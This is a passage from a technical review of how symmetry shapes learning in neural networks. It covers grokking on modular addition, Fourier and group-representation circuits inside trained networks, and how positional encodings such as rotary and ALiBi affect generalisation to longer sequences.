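The best run with the correct grouping generalised 2.75 times as fast as its counterpart, but the typical run was slower at two of the three strengths, and some runs never generalised within the limit of 50,000 passes through the data. Even the best result is far below a hundredfold gain. The two experiments differ in architecture, training share and type of loss, so the gap between their results suggests that the unlabelled cells contributed a lot but can't measure how much.

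The result for a − b is harder to fit into the three-stage account. Subtraction is unchanged when both inputs shift equally in the same direction, whereas addition is unchanged when they shift equally in opposite directions, so this loss favoured the wrong invariance. Networks still learned addition. Howe's explanation is that both rules need the same features, the angles of a and b, and differ only in how they combine them. If so, whether a network generalises depends more on acquiring the right features than on early pressure towards the right invariance.

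### Other explanations of grokking

Most rival accounts don't mention symmetry. One of the oldest is based on the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. As *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) summarises it, large initial weights make it easy to fit the training data without generalising, and weight decay then slowly brings the network to smaller weights that generalise. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) argues that the norm causally determines the delay before generalisation. Howe cites a law of this kind for networks held at a fixed norm, in which the time to generalisation grows exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling when the norm rises by a tenth of its critical value.

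Howe's experiments support the norm's role in timing. Holding the norm at a low value made networks generalise 8.6 times as fast in the median case and up to 22 times as fast, although it gave them no information about addition. But a falling norm isn't always necessary. *Two Speeds of Learning* cites networks that learned modular addition without weight decay while their norm rose. Howe also recorded how the norm changed in runs grouped by a + b, where it rose well above its usual level, and imposed the same changes on ordinary training. None of the 15 runs with imposed changes generalised, although most of the runs they were copied from had. The structure of the loss therefore made a difference that the norm can't explain.

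A related idea, circuit efficiency, holds that a network contains two competing mechanisms, one that memorises and one that generalises. Both fit the training data, but the generalising one takes longer to form and needs smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favours it. Evidence of this competition comes from sparse parity, a task whose answer depends on only a few of the input digits. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* describes a finding that a small set of neurons grows rapidly around the transition while most of the others decay.

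A third account attributes grokking to a late move from a nearly fixed kernel to feature learning, and experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues support it. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) applies this account to transformers. Tian and colleagues offer a geometric alternative, in which grokking occurs when training first reaches weights that fit only the training data and later moves to weights that also fit the validation data.

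Hwang and Park regard their account as complementary to these. They argue that initialisation and output scale affect when features change, while symmetry determines the direction of the change. There is good evidence for separating timing from outcome. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on renamed addition, every run generalised, but the midpoint of the transition ranged from 13,000 to 21,000 updates, and about 93 per cent of that variation came from the random seed used in training.

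Evidence also suggests that structure determines what a network learns. Gu and colleagues built tables with 64 possible answers. Each answer combined a binary digit that follows addition modulo 2 with one of 32 values from a random Latin square. After training on 30 per cent of the cells, networks typically got the binary digit right in 98 per cent of unseen cells, but the whole answer in only 0.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. When addition modulo 32 replaced the random Latin square, accuracy on the whole answer rose to 91 per cent.

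These networks generalised on the parts of the answer with a regular structure. That fits the claim that symmetry guides learning, but it fits a preference for small weights equally well, since a network needs smaller weights to represent a regular part than a random one. The two explanations are compatible if addition has a solution with small weights because addition is symmetric. A network can then acquire the symmetry by finding that solution, without first learning commutativity or associativity as separate rules.

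## Shift equivariance inside trained networks

If a network acquires the symmetry of addition by finding a solution with small weights, the symmetry should be visible in those weights. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out what each part of their transformer for addition modulo 113 computes. They found a circuit, a set of weights that together carry out one identifiable computation.

### From angles to scores

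For each of five frequencies k, the network converts a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles, 2πka/p and 2πkb/p. Its middle layers multiply these numbers together, which gives the cosine and sine of the summed angle by the school identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

The output layer compares the summed angle with the angle of each candidate answer c and adds up the results for all the frequencies. The score for c is approximately

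S(c; a,b) = Σ sₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where sₖ is the strength of frequency k. Modulo 5 there are only two distinct frequencies. With both at strength 1, the input (1,2) gives these scores:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer, 3, the highest score, but adding them widens its lead. The lead matters more for a large p. Modulo 113, frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is wrong by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is one step short of a full turn of 113. Frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer −0.990. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At equal strengths, their scores add up to 5 for the right answer and to no more than 2.6 for any other.

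The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those scores with the formula's, the test loss fell to about a fifth of what it had been. Removing the output directions for the five frequencies made the network perform worse than uniform guessing, while removing everything else from the scores cut the loss by 70 per cent. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm, with similar interventions, in networks that read their inputs one at a time. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a hidden unit of a transformer trained on a more complex arithmetic task closely matches the theoretical pattern for a single frequency.

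The circuit formed well before the network generalised. Nanda and colleagues tracked the network's performance with only the five frequencies, and its performance on the training data without them. The network had memorised its training data after about 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually came to rely on the circuit for the same training examples, but the test loss did not visibly change. The test loss fell only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution. A network can therefore contain a symmetric component for a long time while other components still make its answers wrong.

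### What equivariance settles

The proof that these scores are equivariant takes one line. Add j to a, l to b and j + l to c. The quantity a + b − c doesn't change, so neither does the score:

S(c + j + l; a + j, b + l) = S(c; a,b).

For an opposing shift, l = −j, so every candidate keeps exactly the score it had.

Conversely, if any scores obey this equation, shifting both inputs to 0 gives S(c; a,b) = S(c − a − b; 0,0). The 1,442,897 scores for p = 113 are then the same 113 numbers repeated in every cell, cyclically shifted by a + b. But the equation doesn't determine which of the 113 is the largest. If the largest score were one place off, the network would still be equivariant but would output a + b + 1 in every cell and always be wrong. In the circuit, the largest score is at c = a + b because every cosine reaches its maximum there.

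Nanda and colleagues found that deleting any of the five frequencies from the network raised the loss considerably. But deleting one from the formula leaves the scores exactly equivariant, so these deletions test the circuit and provide little evidence about the symmetry. The better evidence for the symmetry is that the loss fell when they replaced the network's scores with an exactly equivariant formula.

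A perfectly accurate network's answers have every symmetry of addition whatever the network does inside, so they are no evidence that the network itself is symmetric. Only the scores and the hidden activity can show that, and one can be symmetric when the other is not. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured the share of hidden activity that depends only on a + b, which is also the share that remains after averaging over opposing shifts, those that raise a and lower b by the same amount. This share was still small when their networks had largely generalised, so most of the hidden activity still changed under these shifts, and the output layer must have discarded or cancelled much of it.

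### Multiplying every value by u

Addition is also equivariant under multiplication of all values by a nonzero u. The circuit's scores are not, because

S(uc; ua,ub) = Σ sₖ cos(2π(uk)(a + b − c)/p).

The right side is the score that a network with frequency uk instead of k would give c at (a,b). For example, in a network that adds modulo 5 and uses only frequency 1, the wrong answer 2 scores 0.31 at (1,2). Doubling everything modulo 5 changes the input to (2,4), the right answer from 3 to 1, and the wrong answer from 2 to 4, which scores −0.81. The right answer scores 1 both times. Multiplication reorders the wrong answers, but the right answer always scores highest.

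With five frequencies modulo 113, the scores can be equivariant only under multiplication by 1 and by 112 (which is −1). Multiplication by any other u permutes the 56 distinct frequencies in cycles of equal length, and that length is greater than 1 and divides 56. If u mapped the set of five frequencies to itself, the set would consist of whole cycles, so the length would also divide 5, which is impossible. The network's scores therefore lack 110 of the task's 112 multiplication symmetries, even though the network adds correctly.

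The symmetry missing from a single trained network reappears across runs. With other random seeds, Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one network and 40, 44 and 53 in another. Multiplying by u renames the numbers without changing the addition table, and the learner treats all renamings alike. So if the training cells are a random sample, a network with one set of frequencies is exactly as likely as a network with u times that set.

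In the two-layer networks that He and colleagues studied, the situation is reversed. With p = 23 and 512 hidden units, the network learned all 11 frequencies. They proved that an idealised version, with squaring units spread evenly over all frequencies and phases, gives each candidate c a score proportional to −1, plus p/2 if c = a + b, plus p/4 if c = 2a, plus p/4 if c = 2b. Modulo 5 this gives:

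| Input | c = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | −1 | −1 | 0.25 | **1.5** | 0.25 |
| (3,0), after an opposing shift by 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1 | **1.5** | −1 |
| (2,4), after doubling | −1 | **1.5** | −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The scores are not invariant under the opposing shift, because the two false peaks move even though the right answer does not. They are equivariant under multiplication, since doubling moves every score to the doubled candidate. The five-frequency circuit is invariant under the opposing shift but not equivariant under multiplication, yet both it and this network are right on every cell. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier work had found this difference between architectures, with simple networks learning every frequency and transformers learning far fewer. Full accuracy requires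 only that the right answer has the highest score in each cell, so a network can achieve it without sharing all of the task's symmetries.

### Combining rearrangements

The rearrangements of five objects form a group of 120 elements. The product xy means "rearrange by y, then by x", and the order matters. The task is to predict xy from x and y, so the table has 14,400 cells. Instead of shifting each input, one can multiply x by g on the left and y by h on the right, which changes the answer from xy to gxyh.

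The counterpart of angles here is a representation, which assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying the matrices of x and y gives the matrix of xy. A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. For addition modulo p, the irreducible representations are the rotations at each frequency, plus a trivial one that assigns 1 to everything. The group of rearrangements of five objects has seven irreducible representations, including one made of 4-by-4 matrices that describes how the objects move.

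Two groups of researchers interpret the same kind of trained network differently. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found that each hidden unit uses a single irreducible representation. They proposed that the network multiplies the matrices of x and y and scores each candidate z by the trace of the matrix for xyz⁻¹. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, and it is largest when z = xy. Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed an algorithm based on cosets, such as the set of 24 rearrangements that move object j to place i. In their interpretation, a hidden unit stays near zero when xy belongs to its coset, and otherwise raises the scores of candidates outside it.

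Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a circuit that explains both observations. For the 4-by-4 representation, their formula reduces to something one can follow by hand. Give the five places different numbers v₁ to v₅. There is one hidden unit for each pair (i,j), 25 in all, and each works as follows:

1. It looks up the number of the place that x moves to i.
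2. It subtracts the number of the place that y moves j to.
3. It keeps the result if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero.
4. The output layer subtracts that result from the score of every candidate z that moves j to i.

If xy really does move j to i, the two places are the same and the difference is zero, so the right answer loses nothing. Adding up all 25 units gives z the score

−Σ max(0, v_w(m) − v_m), with w = x⁻¹zy⁻¹,

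apart from a constant, where m runs over the five places. For the right answer, w is the identity and the score is 0. Any other w must move some place to one with a higher number, so every wrong answer has a negative score.

Chughtai and colleagues observed that each unit uses a single representation, and Stander and colleagues observed that each unit is zero when xy belongs to its coset. Neither reading explained how the units combine. Researchers still use the coset idea. A July 2026 abstract on Mila's page *Sihui Wei* reports that networks trained on a related family of groups, the even rearrangements, learn graphs whose points are cosets.

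The scores in this circuit depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. Replacing x by gx, y by yh and z by gzh leaves that expression unchanged, so the scores are equivariant in both inputs. For addition, the expression becomes c − a − b, which gives the shift equivariance of the simpler circuit.

Opposing shifts behave differently when order matters. Replacing x by xg and y by g⁻¹y preserves the product but turns w into g⁻¹wg. With the places numbered 1 to 5, a candidate whose w swaps places 1 and 2 scores −1, and an opposing shift can turn this w into a swap of places 1 and 5, which scores −4. The right answer still scores 0. The trace formula would give both swaps the same score, so the two accounts differ in their predictions for the losing candidates.

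### From 14,400 inputs to one

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by trying to turn it into a proof that a given network is accurate. The obvious proof is to run the network on all 14,400 inputs. If the explanation is right, a shorter one should exist. Their program has four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the circuit exactly.
2. It computes how far the right answer leads in the idealised network. Equivariance makes this lead the same for every input, so checking one input is enough.
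3. For each input, it computes an upper limit on the difference between the real and the idealised scores.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead exceeds the limit.

The real network is guaranteed to be right on every input counted in the last step. Equivariance establishes most of what step 2 needs, but the check must also confirm that the score peaks at the identity, because an equivariant network could still answer a + b + 1. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, since a poor idealisation makes the limit in step 3 too large and the program then counts few inputs or none. The running time grows with the cube of the group's size for the obvious proof and with the square for the shorter one.

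They trained 100 networks, whose true accuracy averaged 100 per cent. For 45 of them, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. (In an earlier version of the work, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) measured 0.61 and 2.01 seconds, so the program took 30 per cent of the time needed to run every input.) A similar program based on the coset reading gave no accuracy guarantee for any network.

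The guarantee was zero for roughly half of the networks. A low guarantee doesn't refute an explanation, because the limits in the proof may be too loose. But when Wu and colleagues inspected the weights, they found that 45 of the networks departed from the circuit in one of two ways. In some, the numbers v₁ to v₅ varied between hidden units. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights, so training had probably stopped at a poorer solution. In others, some of the pairs (i,j) had no hidden unit, and the remaining units may approximate the full sum. Either fault invalidates the proof of equivariance, yet the networks still answered correctly. Exact equivariance of this form is therefore one way to get the table right, but about half of the networks did so without it. It is unknown how close their scores were to being equivariant.

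The test also exposed a weakness in a more common kind of evidence, which comes from altering parts of a network and measuring the effect on its performance. Stander and colleagues had used such interventions to support their reading. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, and the results still favoured that algorithm. Interventions like these can provide strong evidence against an explanation, but only weak evidence for it.

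### Why training selects these features

The first theoretical explanations described networks at the end of training. Morwani and colleagues proved in 2023 that, in networks with one hidden layer of squaring units, the solution with the largest margin for a given size of weights has the structure that Chughtai and colleagues had observed. Their proof uses a non-standard measure of the size of the weights. Results of this kind identify a good solution but don't show how gradient descent reaches it.

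In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) started from the training data instead. For a fixed first input a, the answer is the second input shifted by a. They showed that when all the weights are small, the leading part of the gradient depends on the data through these p shifts. Because the order of the shifts doesn't affect the result, they share a set of eigenvectors, which are patterns that a shift only multiplies by a constant. These eigenvectors are the waves of the p frequencies. He and colleagues had assumed that waves were the right way to describe the weights, whereas Wang, Yao and colleagues derived them from the shift structure of the examples.

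In this approximation, every frequency in every hidden unit develops independently. Each frequency has three components in a unit: one in the weights for a, one in the weights for b and one in the output weights. Each component grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. Growth is slow at first and then very fast, so the first frequency to reach the fast stage dominates the unit. Weight decay also shrinks all three components, and if no frequency in a unit reaches the fast stage soon enough, the unit's weights shrink towards zero.

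Wang and colleagues showed this filtering by training a network on 80 per cent of the table with a tenth of the training labels replaced at random. Without weight decay, the network fitted every training label, including the random ones, and got none of the test cells right. With a decay of 0.0001, it fitted nearly all the training labels and also generalised. At 0.0005 it generalised without fitting the random labels, and at 0.001 it failed to train. Most hidden units shrank towards zero, and those that grew had one dominant frequency. Hwang and Park's network generalised without weight decay from the same share of the table, so the random labels probably explain why this one did not.

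Missing cells and random labels disturb the shift structure that the argument relies on. Wang and colleagues proved that this disturbance adds an error to the early gradient. The error averages zero over random training sets, and its variance shrinks with the cube of p. The symmetry of the full table therefore still shapes the gradient when the network sees only part of the table, at least while the weights are small. The same method predicted a different set of waves for XOR, which compares binary digits, and experiments found them.

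Which frequency wins in a given unit depends on chance, and He and colleagues compare the process to a lottery. Each frequency starts with a random size and a random phase (its position on the circle), and the winner tends to start large, with an output phase close to twice its input phase. In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues extended the theory to every finite group in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. In a two-layer network with squaring units, each unit converges with probability one to a single irreducible representation and its mirror image (the counterpart of frequency p − k). *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* (Wang and Wang, 2025) had argued more abstractly that constraints such as group invariance split training into independent paths.

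The June theorem describes training on an approximate loss, which is accurate while the scores are small. He and colleagues proved that the approximate path stays close to the true one for any fixed length of time if the initial scale is small enough, but the convergence to a single representation occurs as time goes to infinity. Training on the true loss may therefore not always converge in this way, and *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a single unit on the full addition table does not always lead to a single frequency.

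The theory also doesn't yet predict which representations ordinary networks learn most often. The rearrangements of five objects have two irreducible representations made of 4-by-4 matrices, and Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned one of them much more often than the other. For squaring units, random starting weights make two such representations equally likely. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of hidden units the circuit needs, which is at least 25 for the common representation and at least 100 for the rare one. Their networks used ReLU units, which need a complete set of pairs for exact equivariance, so which representation a network learns may depend on how units work together as well as on each unit's starting weights.

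The June paper trains on the complete table, leaving no cells to test generalisation, and its conclusion lists training on a partial table as an open problem. He and colleagues trained a network on 75 per cent of the table for p = 23 in their earlier paper. The first layer adds the weights for a and b without distinguishing the slots, so the network is exactly invariant under swapping a and b from the start. At the end of memorisation, the network was right on the training cells and their mirror images but failed on the other test cells, as the orbit argument predicts for a network whose only useful symmetry is the swap. Each hidden unit still contained a mixture of frequencies at that point. The test loss then fell sharply while the dominant frequency in each unit kept growing and weight decay removed the others.

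## Shifts of position and sequences longer than those in training

The addition table for a given p has a fixed size, so a random sample of it can include every input value and every sum. Sequences can be any length, and a network trained on short ones may later have to handle much longer ones. Symmetry under shifts of position might help with this length generalisation. If a rule connects two symbols three places apart, a shift-symmetric network connects them in the same way wherever they appear, including at positions beyond the end of every training sequence.

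### Attention and the encoding of position

A transformer moves information between places in a sequence through attention. Each attention head computes three lists of numbers for every token (a word, part of a word or other symbol): a query, a key and a value. The head scores an earlier token by multiplying each entry of that token's key by the matching entry of the current token's query and adding up the results. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the values. In the networks described here, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, a restriction called causal masking.

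These scores do not depend on where the tokens stand, so most transformers add a code for position.

| Encoding | How position enters | Does the position code depend only on the offset? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | Each position has its own trained vector, added to the token's vector | No |
| Sinusoidal absolute | Each position has a fixed vector of sines and cosines, added in the same way | Only for some weights |
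| Rotary (RoPE) | Queries and keys turn through an angle proportional to their position | Yes |
| ALiBi | The score falls in proportion to the distance | Yes |
| T5 | Each distance adds a trained number to the score, and far distances share one number | Yes |
| None (NoPE) | Only causal masking distinguishes positions | There is no code |

Rotary encoding is the industry standard for large language models, according to Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. For a pair with angle θ, it turns the query arrow q at position n by nθ and the key arrow k at position t by tθ. Write R(α) for a turn by α. The pair then contributes

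R(nθ)q · R(tθ)k = q · R((t − n)θ)k

to the score, because turning both arrows back by nθ leaves their dot product unchanged. Adding up all the pairs gives a score that depends on the two tokens and on the offset t − n, but not on n or t separately.

Suppose θ is 10 degrees, the query arrow starts at 0 degrees and every key arrow starts at 20. With the query at position 12 and the key at position 10, both arrows end at 120 degrees, which gives the highest possible score. At positions 47 and 45, both end at 470 degrees and the score is the same. So this head attends two places back anywhere in the sequence. It also gives the top score to the token 38 places back, because 36 steps of 10 degrees make a full turn. Pairs with other angles break the tie, just as extra frequencies do in the circuit for modular addition.

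### Copying the token K places back

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, built a task that requires only this ability. The input is a random sequence of tokens of 20 kinds, and the correct output is the token K places before the last. They trained a network with a single attention head and an output layer on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens, then tested it on sequences of up to 48.

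For K = 1, accuracy with rotary encoding fell from 1.00 at length 12 to 0.83 at length 48, averaged over eight runs. With learned absolute positions, accuracy was also 1.00 within the training range but dropped to about 0.07 on longer sequences, where guessing gives 0.05. The same gap between the encodings appeared for K = 2 and K = 3.

The absolute encoding fails because part of it is never trained. Training sequences of up to 16 tokens occupy positions 0 to 15, so the vectors for later positions have a gradient of exactly zero. These vectors keep their random starting values without weight decay and shrink towards zero with it, so in either case they contain no information about the task. On long sequences, the head's attention went to a fixed position inside the training range. With the strongest weight decay and K = 2, this position was 12.7 on average, close to 13, the target's position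 in the longest training sequences. Stretching the trained vectors over the longer sequence did not raise accuracy above chance.

A larger network, with two layers and four heads, provides a check on this explanation. Its task was to shift a whole sequence by three places. With absolute positions, its accuracy was 0.66, 0.51 and 0.37 at lengths 24, 32 and 48. These figures are close to the fractions of each sequence that the 16 training positions cover, which are 0.67, 0.50 and 0.33. Lucky guesses can account for most of the excess at length 48. With rotary encoding, accuracy at length 48 was 1.00.

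The errors of the rotary network at K = 1 have another cause. In every run and at every length, average attention was highest at the right offset. But softmax weights must add up to 1, and a longer sequence has more tokens to share them. In a sequence of length L, the weight on the right token is

a(L) = 1/(1 + (L − 1)r),

where r is the average weight of the other tokens as a fraction of the right token's weight. Singh and colleagues call this dilution. By the curves they fitted, the weight falls from about 94 per cent at length 12 to 54 per cent at length 48 for K = 1, and from 88 to 73 per cent for K = 2. At K = 2 the network was still right every time at length 48, presumably because the remaining weight was spread thinly over many different tokens.

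The shift symmetry holds for the scores but not for the weights, because the softmax total includes every token back to the start of the sequence. How quickly the weight at the right offset falls as the sequence gets longer depends on how sharply the score peaks there. Reducing the width of the queries and keys from 64 numbers to 16 left fewer pairs to sharpen the peak. Accuracy at K = 2 and length 48 fell from 1.00 to 0.41, although the symmetry was the same at both widths.

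### The same symmetry with different results

ALiBi's position code has the same offset symmetry, but it always favours the nearest tokens. In the copying task, its accuracy was about 0.97 for K = 1 but only 0.11 to 0.13 for K = 2, where the head attended one place back instead of two. Because of the symmetry, the head applied this wrong rule at every length. The T5 scheme can learn any of these offsets, but its far distances share one trained number, so training can't suppress them separately. Its accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.44.

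Singh and colleagues also kept the rotary encoding but replaced softmax with the raw scores divided by the length. For K = 2, this network reached 0.96 within the training range but fell to 0.07 at length 48, although its scores still depended only on tokens and offsets.

Two pairs of positions belong to the same orbit under shifts if they have the same offset. Training sequences of up to 16 tokens contain offsets of 0 to 15 places. A sequence of 48 tokens also contains offsets of 16 to 47, which form 32 new orbits. The right token is at an offset seen in training, but many of the tokens competing with it are at new offsets, and the symmetry does not limit their scores. A head with 32 rotary pairs can fit the training offsets and still produce large scores at the new ones.

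With softmax, training produced a more orderly solution. The keys of all tokens had a large component in one common direction, and the queries had a component in that direction turned back by K places, like the arrows at 20 and 0 degrees in the example. The average score is then a sum of waves that all peak at the right offset, so no other offset can have a higher average score. For K = 2, the alignment between the query and key directions after the turn was 0.83 with softmax and 0.11 without softmax, where 1 is perfect alignment.

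Singh and colleagues proved that only this alignment gives the target the highest average score the waves can produce, but they leave open whether gradient descent must find it. Extrapolation does not always require softmax. They cite a 2024 proof by Sabbaghi and colleagues that a linear transformer with relative positions extrapolates on a regression task.

Offset symmetry therefore guarantees only that the same two tokens at the same distance get the same position-dependent score in a longer sequence. A correct answer also requires that the head has learned the right offset, scores the new offsets lower, and keeps enough weight on the right token.

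### Which targets keep their place in a longer sequence

A theory from October 2026 extends this analysis to other tasks. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, define a measure that anyone can compute without training a transformer:

1. Fit the scores of a single head, using positions alone, so that each position in a sequence of length 20 attends to its correct target.
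2. Apply the same scores to a longer sequence.
3. Count the share of new positions at which the highest score is still on the correct target.

For rotary encoding, this share is 1 if the target is the previous token and 0 if it is half a sequence back, because the latter distance grows with sequence length.

Their main theorem covers heads whose score depends only on the offset and has a single highest peak, say c places back. Every position with at least c tokens before it attends c places back, whatever the sequence length. As the sequence grows, the share of correct targets therefore approaches 1 only if the correct target is c places back at nearly all new positions. The encoding must also be able to produce a peak at that distance and solve the task at the training length. ALiBi's position code can't do this for any target other than the current token.

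The condition about a single peak matters because a score that keeps rising with distance always selects the first token, however long the sequence is. The slowest wave in a rotary code with 16 pairs can rise for more than 8,000 places, so a rotary head could in principle use it to find the first token. The head fitted at length 20 does not learn this solution, and its share of correct targets falls from 0.80 at length 30 to 0.04 at length 512.

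Han and colleagues compared their measure with 2,625 results from trained transformers, covering five encodings, seven tasks, three network sizes, five test lengths and five random seeds. In one-layer networks, six of the 35 combinations of encoding and task generalised. All six had a measure of 1.00, and none of the other 29 exceeded 0.36. This table gives some of the results at length 60, after training on sequences of up to 20 tokens.

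| Encoding | Target | Measure | Accuracy, one layer | Accuracy, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | Previous token | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Rotary | Half a sequence back | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Learned absolute | Previous token | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Learned absolute | First token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sinusoidal | Three places back | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ALiBi | Previous token | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
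| None | First token | 0.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The perfect separation is less impressive as a prediction than it looks, because a simple rule did about as well, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. The rule is that relative encodings extend fixed distances and absolute encodings extend fixed positions. The theory is valuable because this rule follows from it. The measure can also be wrong about a trained network. For rotary encoding and the first token at length 30, the measure was 0.80 but actual accuracy was 0.13.

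ALiBi's result for the previous token seems to conflict with the 0.97 that Singh and colleagues found with a single head. The likely explanation is that a head can use the content of the current token to lower that token's own score, so that the previous token scores highest. Singh and colleagues describe this mechanism for rotary encoding at K = 1. The one-layer ALiBi networks in the other experiment had much less training and may not have learned it.

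The learned absolute encoding has no offset symmetry, yet it handles the first token perfectly because that target never moves. Offset symmetry is a handicap when the target's position is fixed, which is another case of a network having a symmetry that the task lacks. When the target was always at position 2 or position 5, one-layer rotary networks failed to learn even the training sequences, with accuracies of 0.31 and 0.20 respectively, while both absolute encodings scored at least 0.97 at length 80.

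Even when the target is at a fixed distance, the position encoding doesn't have to be symmetric. Singh and colleagues cite a 2023 method that numbers the positions in training sequences at random from a larger range, so that the vectors for later positions also receive training. This restores length generalisation with absolute positions. The task still requires the head's choice of target to move with the current token, but the head can learn this in training without a symmetric encoding.

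### Solutions that exist and solutions that training selects

For any fixed distance, a sinusoidal head with the right weights has exactly the same offset symmetry as a rotary head, so it finds the right target at every length. But Han and colleagues found that fitting the head at length 20 does not produce those weights. When the target was the previous token, 45% of targets were correct at length 60 with 16 frequencies, and none were correct with 32. Extra frequencies allow more possible solutions, but fitting doesn't favour the symmetric ones.

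An influential line of theory mainly concerns which solutions exist. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to computations a transformer can perform. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced a restricted version, RASP-L, and conjectured that transformers are likely to generalise to sequences longer than those in training if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

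A later language, C-RASP, builds its programs from counts of earlier positions that meet some condition. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved that length generalisation is guaranteed for tasks that such programs solve. The theory has done well in experiments. In a set of test problems described in *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), trained transformers generalised to longer inputs on the problems that C-RASP can express and failed on the others.

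*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive framework its authors know of. It also notes that no algorithm can compute, for every C-RASP program, how long the training sequences must be. Restricted versions of the language have computable bounds, but these grow exponentially.

Shift symmetry is one of the assumptions behind the guarantee. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the theorems describe an idealised learner that trains on ever longer sequences. In this learner, the interaction between two positions may depend only on the difference between them, and must be zero beyond some distance. Copying the token K places back meets both conditions.

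According to *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026), programs that use relations between positions have this guarantee only with absolute encodings. Yet learned absolute positions failed in the copying experiment. The two results are compatible because ordinary gradient descent on short sequences does not impose the shift symmetry that the theorem assumes. Rotary encoding builds that symmetry into the attention scores, so the model doesn't have to learn it.

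*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) raises a similar doubt about whether transformers will learn the solutions they can represent. It suggests that large transformers with random starting weights will mix many computations together, so a task with a short program may still be hard to learn.

Experiments that change only the training support this distinction. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained rotary transformers to copy strings of up to 16 characters. Copying extended to longer strings only when the same network also learned a related retrieval task on strings of up to 32 characters. Training it to reverse long strings instead did not help, so exposure to greater lengths was not enough.

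The outcome also varied noticeably with the random starting weights, even when the data were identical. As transfer improved, the two tasks generally shared more attention heads. All of these rotary networks had the same offset symmetry, so it can't explain which of them generalised to longer sequences.

In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) found that longer training can worsen performance on texts longer than those in training. They trained transformers with 400 million weights on texts of about 2,000 tokens and tested them on texts two to four times as long. With weight decay, performance peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, it peaked at 44,000 steps, and the score on a set of retrieval tasks was 55 per cent higher. Weight decay helps networks generalise on modular addition, but here it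 made them fit the training length too closely.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, can help a language model handle texts longer than those in training when it is applied just before each layer's first multiplication by weights. Researchers tested this on SmolLM3, a language model with three billion weights, after limiting its rotary layers to the most recent 4,000 tokens. Without dropout, further training at a length of 4,000 tokens left the model unable to find a single fact in a text of 8,000 tokens, with or without weight decay. With dropout, it found the fact every time in texts of up to 256,000 tokens, or 64 times the training length. However, its score on a broader set of tasks at the training length fell from 83.5 to 74.1.

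These results also limit what dilution can explain. Singh and colleagues expect dilution to degrade large rotary models beyond their training length. But the original SmolLM3 fell from 100 per cent on the single-fact test at 4,000 tokens to zero at 8,000. If r stays the same, doubling the length at most roughly halves the weight on the right token, although losses could build up over many layers. Unfamiliar offsets in the rotary layers can't be the whole explanation either, because the version with limited rotary layers had no unfamiliar offsets and still scored zero.

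### Rules that do not depend on distance

Nevermann and Gros kept the sequence length at 256 tokens and varied only the delay after which eight-layer transformers had to copy ten tokens. In training, the delay ranged from 15 to 25 places. All the position encodings did well at those delays, but at other delays rotary encoding did worst and networks with no position encoding did best.

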